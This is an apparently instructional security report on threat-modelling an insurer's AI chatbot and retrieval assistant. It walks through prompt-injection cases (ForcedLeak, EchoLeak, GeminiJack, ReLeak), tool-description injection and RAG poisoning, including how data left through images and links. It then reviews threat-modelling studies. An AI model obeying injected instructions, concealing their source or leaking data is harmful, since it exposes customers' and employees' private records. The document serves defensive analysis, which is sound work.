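Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains how an attacker could hide instructions in an enquiry, which the agent would follow later when an employee used it for ordinary work. The agent could then send customer data to a web address that Salesforce's settings treated as safe. One such address had expired, so an attacker could have bought it.

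According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce enforced a list of trusted addresses and regained control of the one that had expired. Both repairs limit where data can go, regardless of what the model reads. Salesforce had such a limit from the start, but it failed because nobody kept the list up to date. Tarnbrook would need to review its own permission rules regularly for the same reason.

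Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions. Many companies connect chatbots to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server provides a description of each of its tools in ordinary language, and the chatbot's program adds these descriptions to the text the model reads. Whoever runs the server could use a weather tool's description to try to change how the chatbot uses the refund tool, even in conversations where nobody asks about the weather.

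A filter that inspects only tool results would miss hostile instructions in a tool's description, and customers never see the descriptions. The operator could also replace a harmless description after Tarnbrook had approved it. Tarnbrook can prevent this by keeping a copy of each approved description and rejecting any change until an engineer has read it. Permission checks on the refund tool would limit the damage if the engineer misjudged a description.

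Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, to find out how often attackers try prompt injection on the open web. The researchers looked for phrases typical of such attacks, had a language model classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks, advertising aimed at AI assistants, and instructions meant to keep AI programs away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files.

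Most of the malicious attempts were crude, and many looked like experiments. They increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. It would not have included an attack through Agentforce's web form or a garage's repair notes.

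*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection nevertheless remained first on OWASP's latest list of risks for language-model applications. The small number of incidents could mean that filters are working, that attackers find stolen credentials easier to use, or that victims don't recognise injections. Whichever is true, Tarnbrook should replace the shared account first, because doing so protects against both stolen credentials and customers who ask for other people's records.

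### What would settle the dispute

To compare the two approaches directly, Tarnbrook, or preferably an independent institute, could build three copies of the chatbot with invented customers and money. One would have the best available training and filters, another only structural limits, and the third both. Testers who know exactly how each copy works would then spend several weeks trying to extract money and records, and be paid for each success.

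The institute would also need to run thousands of ordinary customer requests through each copy and count how many it completed without help from staff. Some of the requests should contain harmless instructions from outsiders, such as a garage asking the customer to confirm a date. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions of this kind, which a crude filter would block and a fixed plan might ignore.

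Even if no attempt succeeds, testers need about 30,000 attempts to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they usually aren't, so testers should vary the scenarios as well as the wording.

Incident reports could provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, but companies would have to record whether the attacker used injection or stolen credentials, which filters were running, and what the chatbot's account could do. They would also have to report how many attacks their filters blocked, because a low count of successful attacks could mean either that the filters work or that few attackers tried.

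If skilled testers took almost nothing from the copy with only filters, Tarnbrook could reasonably let its chatbot handle more refunds without approval. If they regularly got past the filters, the choice between filters and limits would depend on whether the testers took more than the staff time and unfinished requests cost on the copy with limits.

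## Internal retrieval systems: who may read a document and who may write one

Tarnbrook's staff assistant can show a document to the wrong employee, or give a handler a false answer that came from a stranger's letter. Its threat model has to cover who may read each document and who could have written it. Unlike the customer chatbot, the assistant can't pay a refund or change an address.

### How the assistant indexes files and answers questions

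Every night, before anyone asks a question, a program builds the index:

1. It collects new letters, emails, reports and notes from the claim files. It runs under a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person, and this one can open every file.
2. It strips out the formatting and splits each document into passages of a few hundred words.
3. It computes an embedding for each passage.
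4. It stores the passage and its embedding in a vector database, which is a database that can find similar embeddings. It adds the claim number, the author and a list of who may open the original.

When a handler asks a question, the assistant answers in five steps:

1. It checks who she is and computes an embedding of her question.
2. It searches the database for the ten passages with the closest embeddings.
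3. It removes passages she may not read, unless the database has already left them out of the search.
4. It puts the remaining passages and the question into a prompt for the language model.
5. It shows her the model's answer, with links to the documents behind it.

Cisco's *AI security reference architectures* describes much the same components and adds that some systems rewrite the question before searching.

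A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them number by number and add up the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a passage at (1, 0) scores 0.8, so the assistant ranks the first passage higher. The score measures only similarity, not whether a passage is true, who wrote it or who may read it.

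### Whose permissions the search uses

Suppose a motor claims handler asks the assistant whether a colleague has ever claimed for an illness. The claims software would block the handler from opening the colleague's medical file, but the assistant's service account can open it. A search without a permission check therefore returns the medical report, even though nobody has attacked the system and the model has worked correctly.

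Telling the model in its system prompt to respect permissions does not reliably enforce them. In 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance on this with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend limiting each query to the user's own permissions at the moment of retrieval. The company's existing access system should make this check, and the filter should run before any results reach the model. If a handler can't open a record in the normal claims software, the assistant shouldn't be able to open it for her.

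AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary of the same guidance, recommends temporary credentials that allow only what the agent needs, like the short-lived key for the chatbot. But on one of AWS's own hosting services, the permissions an operator gives an agent apply to everything it does, and the service's settings can't narrow them for a single request. AWS says an agent that needs finer control can request temporary credentials.

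The guidance applies least privilege to a new kind of program, so it needs little experimental support. Least privilege is harder to apply to an index than to an ordinary database, because the index holds copies of documents whose permissions are stored elsewhere.

### Filtering before the search and after it

Suppose the handler may read a fifth of the collection, and permission has nothing to do with relevance. If the assistant fetches ten passages and then removes the ones she may not read, about two remain on average, and there is an 11% chance (0.8^10) that none do. The assistant would then find nothing, although the eleventh passage might have answered her question.

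Fetching more passages only partly solves this. Fetching fifty leaves ten permitted passages on average, but fewer than ten about 44% of the time. In practice, relevance and permission are often correlated. A motor handler who asks about a dented door may be able to read nearly all the closest passages. If she asks about a driver's injuries, medical reports she may not open could take all ten places.

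A database that filters before the search compares her question only with passages she may read, so it returns the ten best of those. This requires storing permissions with every passage. Some databases also search more slowly or less accurately under a narrow filter, because their shortcuts are designed for searching the whole collection.

Filtering documents either before or after the search keeps forbidden text away from the model. Filtering the finished answer is too late, because the model has already read the passages and may paraphrase them in words the filter doesn't recognise. Filtering after the search can also leak a little information if the assistant reports what it removed. For example, a handler who searches for "fraud investigation" with a colleague's name and sees the message "six results hidden" learns that matching documents exist.

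### Permissions that are out of date or too broad

The permissions in the index are copies, so they become outdated when the originals change. If a manager restricts a claim file at 9 a.m. because it has become a fraud investigation, and the index next refreshes its permissions at 2 a.m., everyone who could read the file before can still question the assistant about it for 17 hours. Deleted documents can remain in the index for the same reason.

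Staff changes cause a similar problem if the index stores the names of individual readers. It is better to store groups, such as "medical claims team", and look up the handler's groups when she asks a question. For restricted and deleted files, the assistant can filter on the copied permissions first, then check with the file store whether she may open each of the ten originals. Ten extra checks per question add little work. They can't restore a passage that an outdated permission wrongly excluded, but that error only inconveniences the handler and doesn't leak information.

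None of this helps if the original permissions are too generous. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that they have permission to see too much. The TikTok is a sketch about an employee who asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that she is about to lose her job.

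Old sharing settings, public links and very large groups can all lead an assistant to expose confidential files to employees, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Before companies had assistants, a badly protected file was fairly safe because nobody knew where to look. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says permission systems relied on files being hard to find, and that software agents can keep searching after a person would give up. He says he has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have it, but he gives no count.

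Many companies do not thoroughly review permissions before giving AI tools access to their data. ITWeb's *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* cites a 2026 survey of 327 IT and security managers by Syskit, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365. Of these, 76% said their organisation had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said it had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand.

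People disagree about what to do with the most sensitive files. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing Amazon Quick from POC to production*, a guide to an Amazon workplace AI product, recommends leaving them out of the collection instead of relying on permissions. Bargury thinks the work of keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is endless, and would put more effort into detecting misuse quickly. His company, Zenity, has a commercial interest in that advice. Detection also raises an alert only after somebody has read the file.

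Leaving files out works when few people need them. Tarnbrook can exclude redundancy plans and investigations into its own staff without making the assistant less useful to claims handlers. The medical team needs to search medical reports, so Tarnbrook has to include those and set their permissions correctly.

### The Copilot email fault

Organisations also use sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to restrict what software may do with a document. Data loss prevention rules can block a program from processing a document with that label, even for a user who is allowed to open it.

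In early 2026, this control failed in Copilot. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that an error in Microsoft's code let Copilot's chat feature summarise labelled emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite rules that should have blocked it. Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January and began deploying a fix in early February. The fault did not affect inboxes, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that a sent email often contains the messages it replies to.

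Microsoft said that people saw only what they were already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. Both points are reasonable. The fault did not show one employee's emails to another, so it was much less serious than a failed permission check. But the companies had decided that an AI system should not process those emails, and the product processed them anyway.

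A permission check would not have caught the fault, because every user passed it. Tarnbrook can test labels separately with a dummy document that is labelled confidential and contains an invented word found nowhere else. A program can query the assistant about that word every morning and raise an alarm if the answer includes anything from the document.

### Who can write into an internal collection

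Only staff can question Tarnbrook's assistant, but many other people can put text in front of it:

- Claimants, doctors, solicitors and garages write most of the letters and reports in the claim files.
- Anyone who knows a handler's email address can send a message, which she may file with a claim.
- Suppliers send invoices and contracts.
- Customers write to the chatbot, and Tarnbrook may file those conversations too.
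- Any employee, or anyone with an employee's password, can add a note or save a document in a shared folder.

A permission list covers only who may open a document. A letter from a dishonest claimant can have correct permissions and still mislead every handler allowed to read it.

### How a planted passage wins the search and changes the answer

An attacker who wants to control an answer has to get the assistant to retrieve a planted passage, and that passage has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) builds an attack around these two conditions.

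The researchers assumed an attacker who could add texts to a collection but could not read it or query the language model. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker also knew nothing about the embedding model. Each planted text contained a copy of the question, since no text is more similar to a question than the question itself. It also contained a short false statement, written by a language model, that supported the attacker's answer.

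The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets and planted five texts per question. In the largest set of tests, the collection held about 2.7 million legitimate texts, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. The results below are for Google's PaLM 2 model and show why the attack needs both parts.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
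|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |
| An instruction to give the attacker's answer | 73% | 62% |

The combined attack succeeded for 99% and 91% of questions on the other two datasets.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to a well-designed assistant. The five planted texts filled nearly all of the five places, so the model saw almost nothing that contradicted them. The attacker also knew exactly how the user would word the question. Zou and colleagues report that the attack held up when they varied its settings, but the models they tested are now several generations old.

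*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) partly answers the first objection. It limits the attacker to one planted text per question, which must outweigh the genuine passages in the same prompt, and reports that both versions of its attack still manipulated answers on several datasets. A claimant who can add only one letter to a file faces the same constraints.

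Handlers' questions are also easy to guess. Suppose a claimant writes in a letter, "Has this customer reported water damage before? The customer has never reported water damage." This looks like clumsy writing and contains no instruction to the model, so a filter for prompt injection has nothing to detect. Zou and colleagues tried two other defences, rewording the question and flagging texts that a language model scores as improbable, but neither was sufficient. A language model wrote the false statements in their tests, which may be why they did not look improbable.

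*RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes an answer. Tarnbrook could try this because it runs the assistant's model itself. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't see the activations.

A simpler defence for some questions is to answer them from the claims database, which claimants can't write to freely. Tarnbrook's database already records whether a customer has reported water damage, so if the assistant answers that question from the database, the letter has no effect on the answer. The assistant would still need the files for questions the database doesn't cover, such as what the plumber thought had caused the leak.

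### EchoLeak

A planted passage can also carry instructions, which is called indirect prompt injection. In a retrieval system, this can expose whatever the person asking may read. Aim Labs, a security research group, demonstrated this against Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 with an attack it called EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send an email to an employee, who did not have to open it or click on anything.

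Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past one defence after another.

| Step | Defence that failed | Boundary that the attack crossed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email with instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | From an outside sender into the text that Copilot can retrieve |
| The employee later asks Copilot about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal information | Nothing kept outside text apart from internal text | From untrusted text to the employee's private data |
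| Copilot writes an answer with an image address that contains some of that data | A filter that removes outside links but missed one way of writing them | From the model's output to the employee's screen |
| The employee's browser loads the image through a Microsoft Teams service, which contacts the attacker's server | A rule that allows images only from approved sites, including that service | From the company to the attacker |

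Copilot had permission to read everything it leaked, because the employee did. Filtering by permission therefore limits an attack like EchoLeak to what one employee can open, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and records no exploitation. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a live AI product. Researchers carried it out, so it is evidence that such a theft was possible but not that criminals had committed one.

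Copilot had a related flaw a year earlier. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), an attacker could use an email to make Copilot hide data in a link, but the attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

### Attacks after EchoLeak

In December 2025, the security company Noma described GeminiJack, a later attack that could get data out of a workplace assistant, Google's Gemini Enterprise. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that a document, calendar invitation or email was enough to trigger it. Noma explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* that an administrator chooses the data sources during setup, and the system then has lasting access to them for every user's questions.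 Google has fixed the flaw.

In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Copilot that the security company Varonis had named SearchLeak. The attack chained three bugs and began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, The Next Web reports. A threat model that covered only hostile documents would have missed it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical but scores its severity at only 6.5. The victim had to click the link, and Microsoft knew of no exploitation.

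Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, described three more attacks on Copilot that need no click. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved when an employee made an ordinary request. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or code that Copilot ran, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Copilot's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from that code, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed all three attacks between 17 September and 15 November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real victims.

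Microsoft has closed each exit that researchers reported, and researchers have found others. This is a good reason to give an assistant very few exits. Tarnbrook's assistant doesn't need to load images or run code, so little would be lost by removing those features. Copilot has many more features, and its users want them.

Reddy and Gujral would also separate outside text from internal text before the model reads either. Marks around the outside text are as unreliable here as in the chatbot. A stricter method is never to put outside emails and internal documents in the same prompt, which would have stopped EchoLeak at the retrieval step. But it would make Tarnbrook's assistant nearly useless, because handlers need to compare outsiders' letters with Tarnbrook's own notes. For claim files, a better compromise is to limit each prompt to documents from one claim. A hostile letter could then expose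 other documents about the same claim, but not a medical report from someone else's.

### Recovering text from stored embeddings

Someone who steals a copy of the vector database may be able to read the passages in it without attacking the assistant. The database usually stores them as ordinary text next to their embeddings, because the assistant has to pass the text to the model.

Embeddings can reveal sensitive text even when the text itself is stored elsewhere, though some teams treat them as harmless numbers. Anyone with access to the embeddings and the model that produced them can test a guess, such as "Mr Hale has diabetes", by computing its embedding and looking for close matches. A program could test every name on a customer list this way in minutes. Researchers have also trained models to turn embeddings back into text. Long passages are harder to reconstruct word for word than short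 ones, but a thief may want only a name and a diagnosis.

The vector database therefore needs the same protection as the claim files. Only the indexing program should be able to write to it, and only the assistant should be able to search it. When Tarnbrook deletes a document, it should also delete the document's embeddings and any old backups of them. Cisco recommends encrypting the stored data but says that none of the common vector databases supports this. This may have changed, so Tarnbrook should check its own database and encrypt the underlying disk if necessary. Encryption protects the data if the disk is stolen, but not from someone with a working password for the database.

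### Controls for the claim-file assistant

| Threat | Main control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A handler asks about a file she may not open | Search only the passages that her own permissions allow | Permissions that were too broad from the start |
| A file becomes restricted during the day | Check the originals before the model reads the passages | Answers that handlers have already received |
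| Permissions are too broad | Review them before launch, and exclude files that few people need | New mistakes after the review |
| A letter contains a false statement | Answer from the claims database where it has a record | Questions that only the letters can answer |
| A letter contains instructions to the model | Put one claim in each prompt | Misleading answers about that claim |
| The answer carries data to an outsider | Show plain text only, and block the assistant's servers from the internet | A handler who copies the answer into an email |
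| Someone steals the vector database | Encrypt it, and give its passwords to two programs only | An intruder who takes over one of those programs |

The links in an answer help with several of these threats, because a handler can open the original and see who wrote it. But the model should not choose the links. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the employee could not tell where the answer had come from. The program that builds the prompt can list every passage it included, with its author, whatever the model writes.

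Handlers will not open every link. If 100 handlers each ask 30 questions a day and spend two minutes checking each answer, the checks take 100 hours of staff time a day. Tarnbrook could require a check only before a decision to pay more than £5,000 or to refuse a claim. A dishonest claimant could then claim £4,900 to avoid the check, so Tarnbrook should also check a random sample of smaller claims.

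### Whether "internal" justifies trust

One argument for trusting internal collections is that EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak have no known victims. Researchers reported these flaws, and Microsoft repaired them. Employees are also easier to identify than strangers and have jobs to lose, which may deter them from planting false documents.

However, the emails in EchoLeak and ReLeak came from outside the company and entered the collection because the company receives email. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence, because an employee whose data leaked through EchoLeak would have noticed at most a broken image.

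The label "internal" is therefore useful only if outsiders can't write to the collection. For claim files, Tarnbrook has most reason to worry about permissions, because a wrong permission can expose a medical report even without an attacker, and then about false statements from claimants, who have an obvious motive.

Tarnbrook could test this order of priorities with its own data. It can use the author field in the index to count how many retrieved passages came from outsiders. Testers with only an email account could send in harmless false statements about invented claims and measure how often the assistant repeats them. Other testers could log in as ordinary handlers and ask 200 questions about files they aren't allowed to open. If no answer revealed anything from those files, Tarnbrook could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such questions cause a leak, provided the questions resemble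 those a curious employee would ask.

Microsoft and Google could provide evidence on a much larger scale by publishing how many injection attempts their filters have blocked in retrieved documents, and whether they have searched old logs for signs of each attack researchers reported. Without such a search, "no known exploitation" may only mean that nobody has checked for it.

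## Whether threat-modelling methods find the threats that matter

Specialists in machine-learning security identified the attacks described so far for Tarnbrook's four systems. An ordinary team with a diagram and a checklist might find most of them or only a few. Researchers can measure this by giving people a description of a system and comparing the threats they list with a list prepared by experts.

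### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the threats listed by the analyst that are valid, and recall is the share of the threats on the reference list that the analyst found.

Suppose an analyst lists 20 threats to the quote API. The experts' reference list has 40, and 15 of the analyst's 20 are on it. Precision is 15/20 = 75%, and recall is 15/40 = 37.5%. The analyst's colleagues will probably notice the five invalid threats when they try to fix them, but nothing will alert them to the 25 missing ones. Low recall is therefore more dangerous than low precision, and a company can't measure it without someone else's list to compare against.

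Precision or recall alone can be misleading. An analyst who lists one obvious threat has 100% precision and 2.5% recall. Someone who copies out the whole ATLAS catalogue would have high recall for attacks on models but low precision.

The scores also depend on the reference list. If the analyst finds a real threat that the experts overlooked, it counts as invalid unless somebody reviews it again. Simple counts treat all threats alike, so missing an unprotected model server lowers recall as much as missing an error message that reveals a table name.

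### Experiments with STRIDE on ordinary software

STRIDE was already popular when Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen published what they describe as the first empirical study of its effectiveness and the effort it requires, *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). They measured how many valid threats 57 final-year master's students in computer science produced per hour, as well as the students' precision and recall.

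*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with two versions of STRIDE. In one, the analyst considers each component alone, and in the other, pairs of components that interact. For Tarnbrook's chatbot, an analyst using the first version would examine the refund tool by itself, while one using the second would examine it together with the program that calls it.

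*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports a repeat of the comparison with 45 students. The two versions differed in recall, but not significantly in precision or in threats found per hour. Two ways of going through the same diagram can therefore seem equally good to the people using them, although one misses more threats.

Students may work differently from engineers who know their own product. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues instead studied fifteen practitioners from two automotive organisations. In each organisation, one team used STRIDE and another analysed the same system with eSTRIDE, a risk-first version. The eSTRIDE teams identified the system's assets, added to the diagram, and then worked through scenarios rather than going element by element.

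Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority threats. In an earlier paper on a single case, Tuma and colleagues report that people using the risk-first method discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who assessed risk last found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early.

With only four teams, the difference could come from the people rather than the method. Still, it is some evidence for combining the diagram with a list of assets, which most writers on AI threat modelling recommend without testing it.

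These experiments show that the order of work affects what analysts find. They can't show whether STRIDE would lead a team to identify model extraction or poisoned training data, because the systems were ordinary software. Repeating them on an AI system would not answer that question if the experts who wrote the reference list also thought in STRIDE's categories, because a threat that both the experts and the analysts miss affects neither score.

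### Scoring attacks by how a system is deployed

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, present a tool that ranks attacks on a machine-learning system. The system's developers first choose an attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answer a questionnaire about what that person can see and change. The tool then computes a score for each attack on a fixed list:

risk = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

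Feasibility depends on whether the attacker meets the conditions for the attack. The success rate comes from published experiments on similar systems, and impact comes from the developers' answers. All three normally lie between 0 and 1. If an attack on the quote API had a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.7, its risk would be about 5 out of 10. For attacks that can also happen physically, such as a sticker on a road sign, the tool combines the two likelihoods.

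One of the tool's questions is how much feedback the attacker gets from the model. If the attacker sees only decisions, the tool scores every attack that needs exact outputs as zero. It would therefore distinguish Tarnbrook's fraud score from its quote API, which the ready-made lists from NIST and others don't do.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations, including an email malware filter and a model that ranks product reviews. The developers who had filled in the questionnaire said whether they agreed with FRAME's five highest-ranked attacks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed each result and rated it together. Their average rating for overall accuracy was 9 out of 10.

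The specialists saw the tool's ranking before they gave an opinion, and they might have rated it lower if they had first written their own. Nobody prepared an independent reference list, so the test did not measure recall. FRAME also covers only attacks on machine learning, so it would never warn Tarnbrook about an administrator who edits the table of fraud scores.

The success rates are another weakness. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications behind them, so the tool may have to use attacks on quite different systems to estimate the risk to an insurance model. A language model extracted the figures, and a manual check of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8. Scores such as 5.984, which the review-ranking model received for its top attack, are far less exact than they look.

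### Language models that write threat models

Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, in *PriMod4AI*, use a language model to find threats to privacy. Their tool extends LINDDUN, a privacy checklist with seven categories. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes each data flow in the diagram: where it starts and ends, what data it carries and how sensitive the data is.
2. For each flow, the tool retrieves seven relevant passages from LINDDUN and from a collection of known privacy attacks on AI, such as membership inference.
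3. A language model reads the passages and the description, then lists the threats to that flow.
4. The tool records the category of each threat, the stage at which it arises and the source of the idea.

The researchers tested PriMod4AI on a face-recognition login and a self-driving car, with two language models. For ordinary privacy threats, they compared it with PILLAR, another tool based on a language model, after a human analyst had removed PILLAR's irrelevant suggestions. PriMod4AI reproduced between 77.5% and 85.2% of PILLAR's results. A result means that a tool found at least one threat of a given category in a given flow, so the two tools could match while naming different threats.

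For the attacks specific to AI, Savaliya and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with, so they measured how often the two language models agreed, which was 78% for the login and about 72% for the car. But both models read from the same collection of attacks and could make the same mistake. The comparison also treated two threat names as the same if they shared slightly more than a fifth of their words, so "model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" would count as one threat.

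Wäspi's master's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (2025), did use human answers. His prototype needs only a data-flow diagram, which it turns into sentences. It uses embeddings of those sentences to find the closest threat descriptions in the OWASP AI Exchange, much as Tarnbrook's staff assistant finds passages. A language model then explains how each threat applies to the system.

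A security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist provided the reference answers. Each read about two invented systems, one that predicts patients' health problems and one that detects anomalies at a bank, then picked four threats to each system from a supplied list. Wäspi used the four most popular choices for each system as the reference and tried 17 settings of the prototype on both. The table gives the results for one of the default settings and for the best setting on each system.

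| Setting | System | Threats listed | Matches with the reference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Health | 3 | 3 of 4 | 100% | 75% |
| Default | Bank | 3 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Best for health | Health | 5 | 4 of 4 | 80% | 100% |
| Best for bank | Bank | 7 | 4 of 4 | 57% | 100% |

The default setting did well on one system and found nothing on the other, so a good result on two examples is weak evidence about a third. Wäspi also chose the best settings after seeing how they performed on the same systems. A fair test would fix the settings before using new diagrams.

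The perfect recall also depends on a reference list of only four threats. The four people named nine different threats to the health system, but Wäspi dropped the five that only one of them had chosen. If all nine had counted, a list of five threats could have reached at most 56% recall. A threat that only one person chose may be a mistake, but it may also be a real threat that the others missed.

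The language models in these tests are much weaker than current ones. In Wäspi's thesis, the smallest model described a threat that had nothing to do with the system, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 4.1 out of 5 for its explanations. A current model would probably write better explanations, but it might not find more threats, because in Wäspi's prototype the search through the OWASP text selects the threats before the model sees them.

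Some results in this field can be mistaken for recall, the share of real threats that a method finds. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025) reports a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1. This means that nearly all of the seven assets in its threat model correspond to parts of one real language model, not that the analysis found 93% of the threats.

He also tested one threat by carrying it out. With the model's safety measure switched on, 70% of the applicable hostile prompts still produced harmful output, compared with 78% without it. Attacking a working system is a good way to check that a listed threat is valid, since the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can't reveal threats that nobody listed.

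### Whether ready-made lists help analysts or narrow their search

The main argument for ready-made lists is that they name attacks a beginner would not think of. The economist in Wäspi's interviews chose membership inference for the health system, as did the other three interviewees. But all four had a list, so the interviews don't show how much it helped.

The study of automotive companies offers indirect support. Tuma and colleagues found that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the analysis. This may be because a structured method makes up for some of what beginners don't know, or because fifteen people were too few to reveal a larger effect.

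The main argument against lists is that they may anchor people, so that the first ideas they see limit what they think of afterwards. A short checklist of broad prompts, such as Shostack's PHANTOM-B, might leave more room for new ideas.

Listing threats separately also makes it easy to miss attacks that work together. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on attackers who collude against a machine-learning model, using the result of one attack to make another more effective. They found 28 papers in which poisoning the training data helps a later attack, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helps another.

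An attacker may send a model thousands of queries to find an input that it gets wrong. The attacker has no use for the other answers but can sell them to someone who wants to copy the model. At Tarnbrook, a dishonest customer who had tried hundreds of combinations on the quote API could sell the prices to a rival insurer.

Duddu and colleagues predict such combinations of attacks by recording what each attack needs and what it gives the attacker. If one attack supplies something another needs, the two may work together. They tested five pairs that earlier research had not covered, and the results agreed with all five predictions.

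In one of these experiments, an attacker tried to tell whether men appeared in 45% or 55% of the photographs used to train a model. Guessing would be right half the time. The attacker was right 70% of the time after preparing with independently trained models, and at least 98% of the time after preparing with copies extracted from the target. In another experiment, the method predicted that poisoning a model would not help someone copy it, and the copies did turn out worse.

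This evidence shows that combined attacks are real, but Duddu and colleagues did not test whether people who use a list overlook combinations, or whether people without one notice them. People working without a list may also think of few combinations.

No list could include every combination of threats. Twenty threats make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and three-step attacks add more. But a list can record what each threat requires and provides, as Duddu and colleagues do and the asset method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues partly does. A team can then search for pairs in which one threat provides what the other requires, instead of reading all 380.

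This would work best for attacks on a single model. The team still needs a diagram that includes both systems to see a path between them, such as the one from the chatbot's address tool to the fraud job.

### An experiment that would decide it

None of these studies gave one group a list made for its type of system and asked another group to analyse the same system without a list. A direct experiment would need three groups:

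- One group uses only a data-flow diagram and the four basic questions.
- Another also gets a general list of threats to AI.
- The last gets the diagram and a list of the same length, written for the type of system in front of them.

The general list matters because the group with the type-specific list might do better simply from having a list. Each group should include beginners and people experienced in machine-learning security, and everyone should analyse the same four deployments: a batch job, a real-time API, a tool-using chatbot and an internal retrieval system.

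Before the experiment, an independent panel would write a reference list of threats for each system, including some that appear on neither ready-made list and some that combine two attacks. Judges who don't know which group an answer came from would then check every threat participants suggest that isn't on the reference list, and valid ones would be added. Testers could settle disagreements by trying the attack on a working copy of the system.

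The researchers should report recall separately for threats on the type-specific list and for all others. The next table shows why, using invented numbers and a reference list of 40 threats, 25 of which are on the type-specific list.

| Group | Found among the 25 listed threats | Found among the 15 other threats | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Type-specific list | 18 | 2 | 50% |

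People who used the type-specific list found a larger share of the threats overall, but only a third as many of the unlisted threats as people who worked without it. If the unlisted threats included the most damaging attacks, a team would be better off without the list. The panel should therefore rate the severity of each threat beforehand.

A second stage could test whether the order matters. After an hour, everyone would continue for another thirty minutes, and the group without a list would receive the type-specific one. If its members then caught up on the listed threats and kept their lead on the unlisted ones, teams should look for threats on their own before opening the list.

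The number of participants needed depends on how much recall varies between people. If recall within a group has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a study needs 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups. Three groups at each of two experience levels would require 216 people. One company could not supply that many, but several universities and employers could together.

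In the meantime, Tarnbrook could learn from its own projects. For each new system, its engineers would spend an hour listing threats before opening any ready-made list or running any tool, and would note where each threat in the final threat model came from. After ten systems, Tarnbrook could compare these notes with its penetration test results to see which serious problems the engineers, the lists and the tools had each missed.

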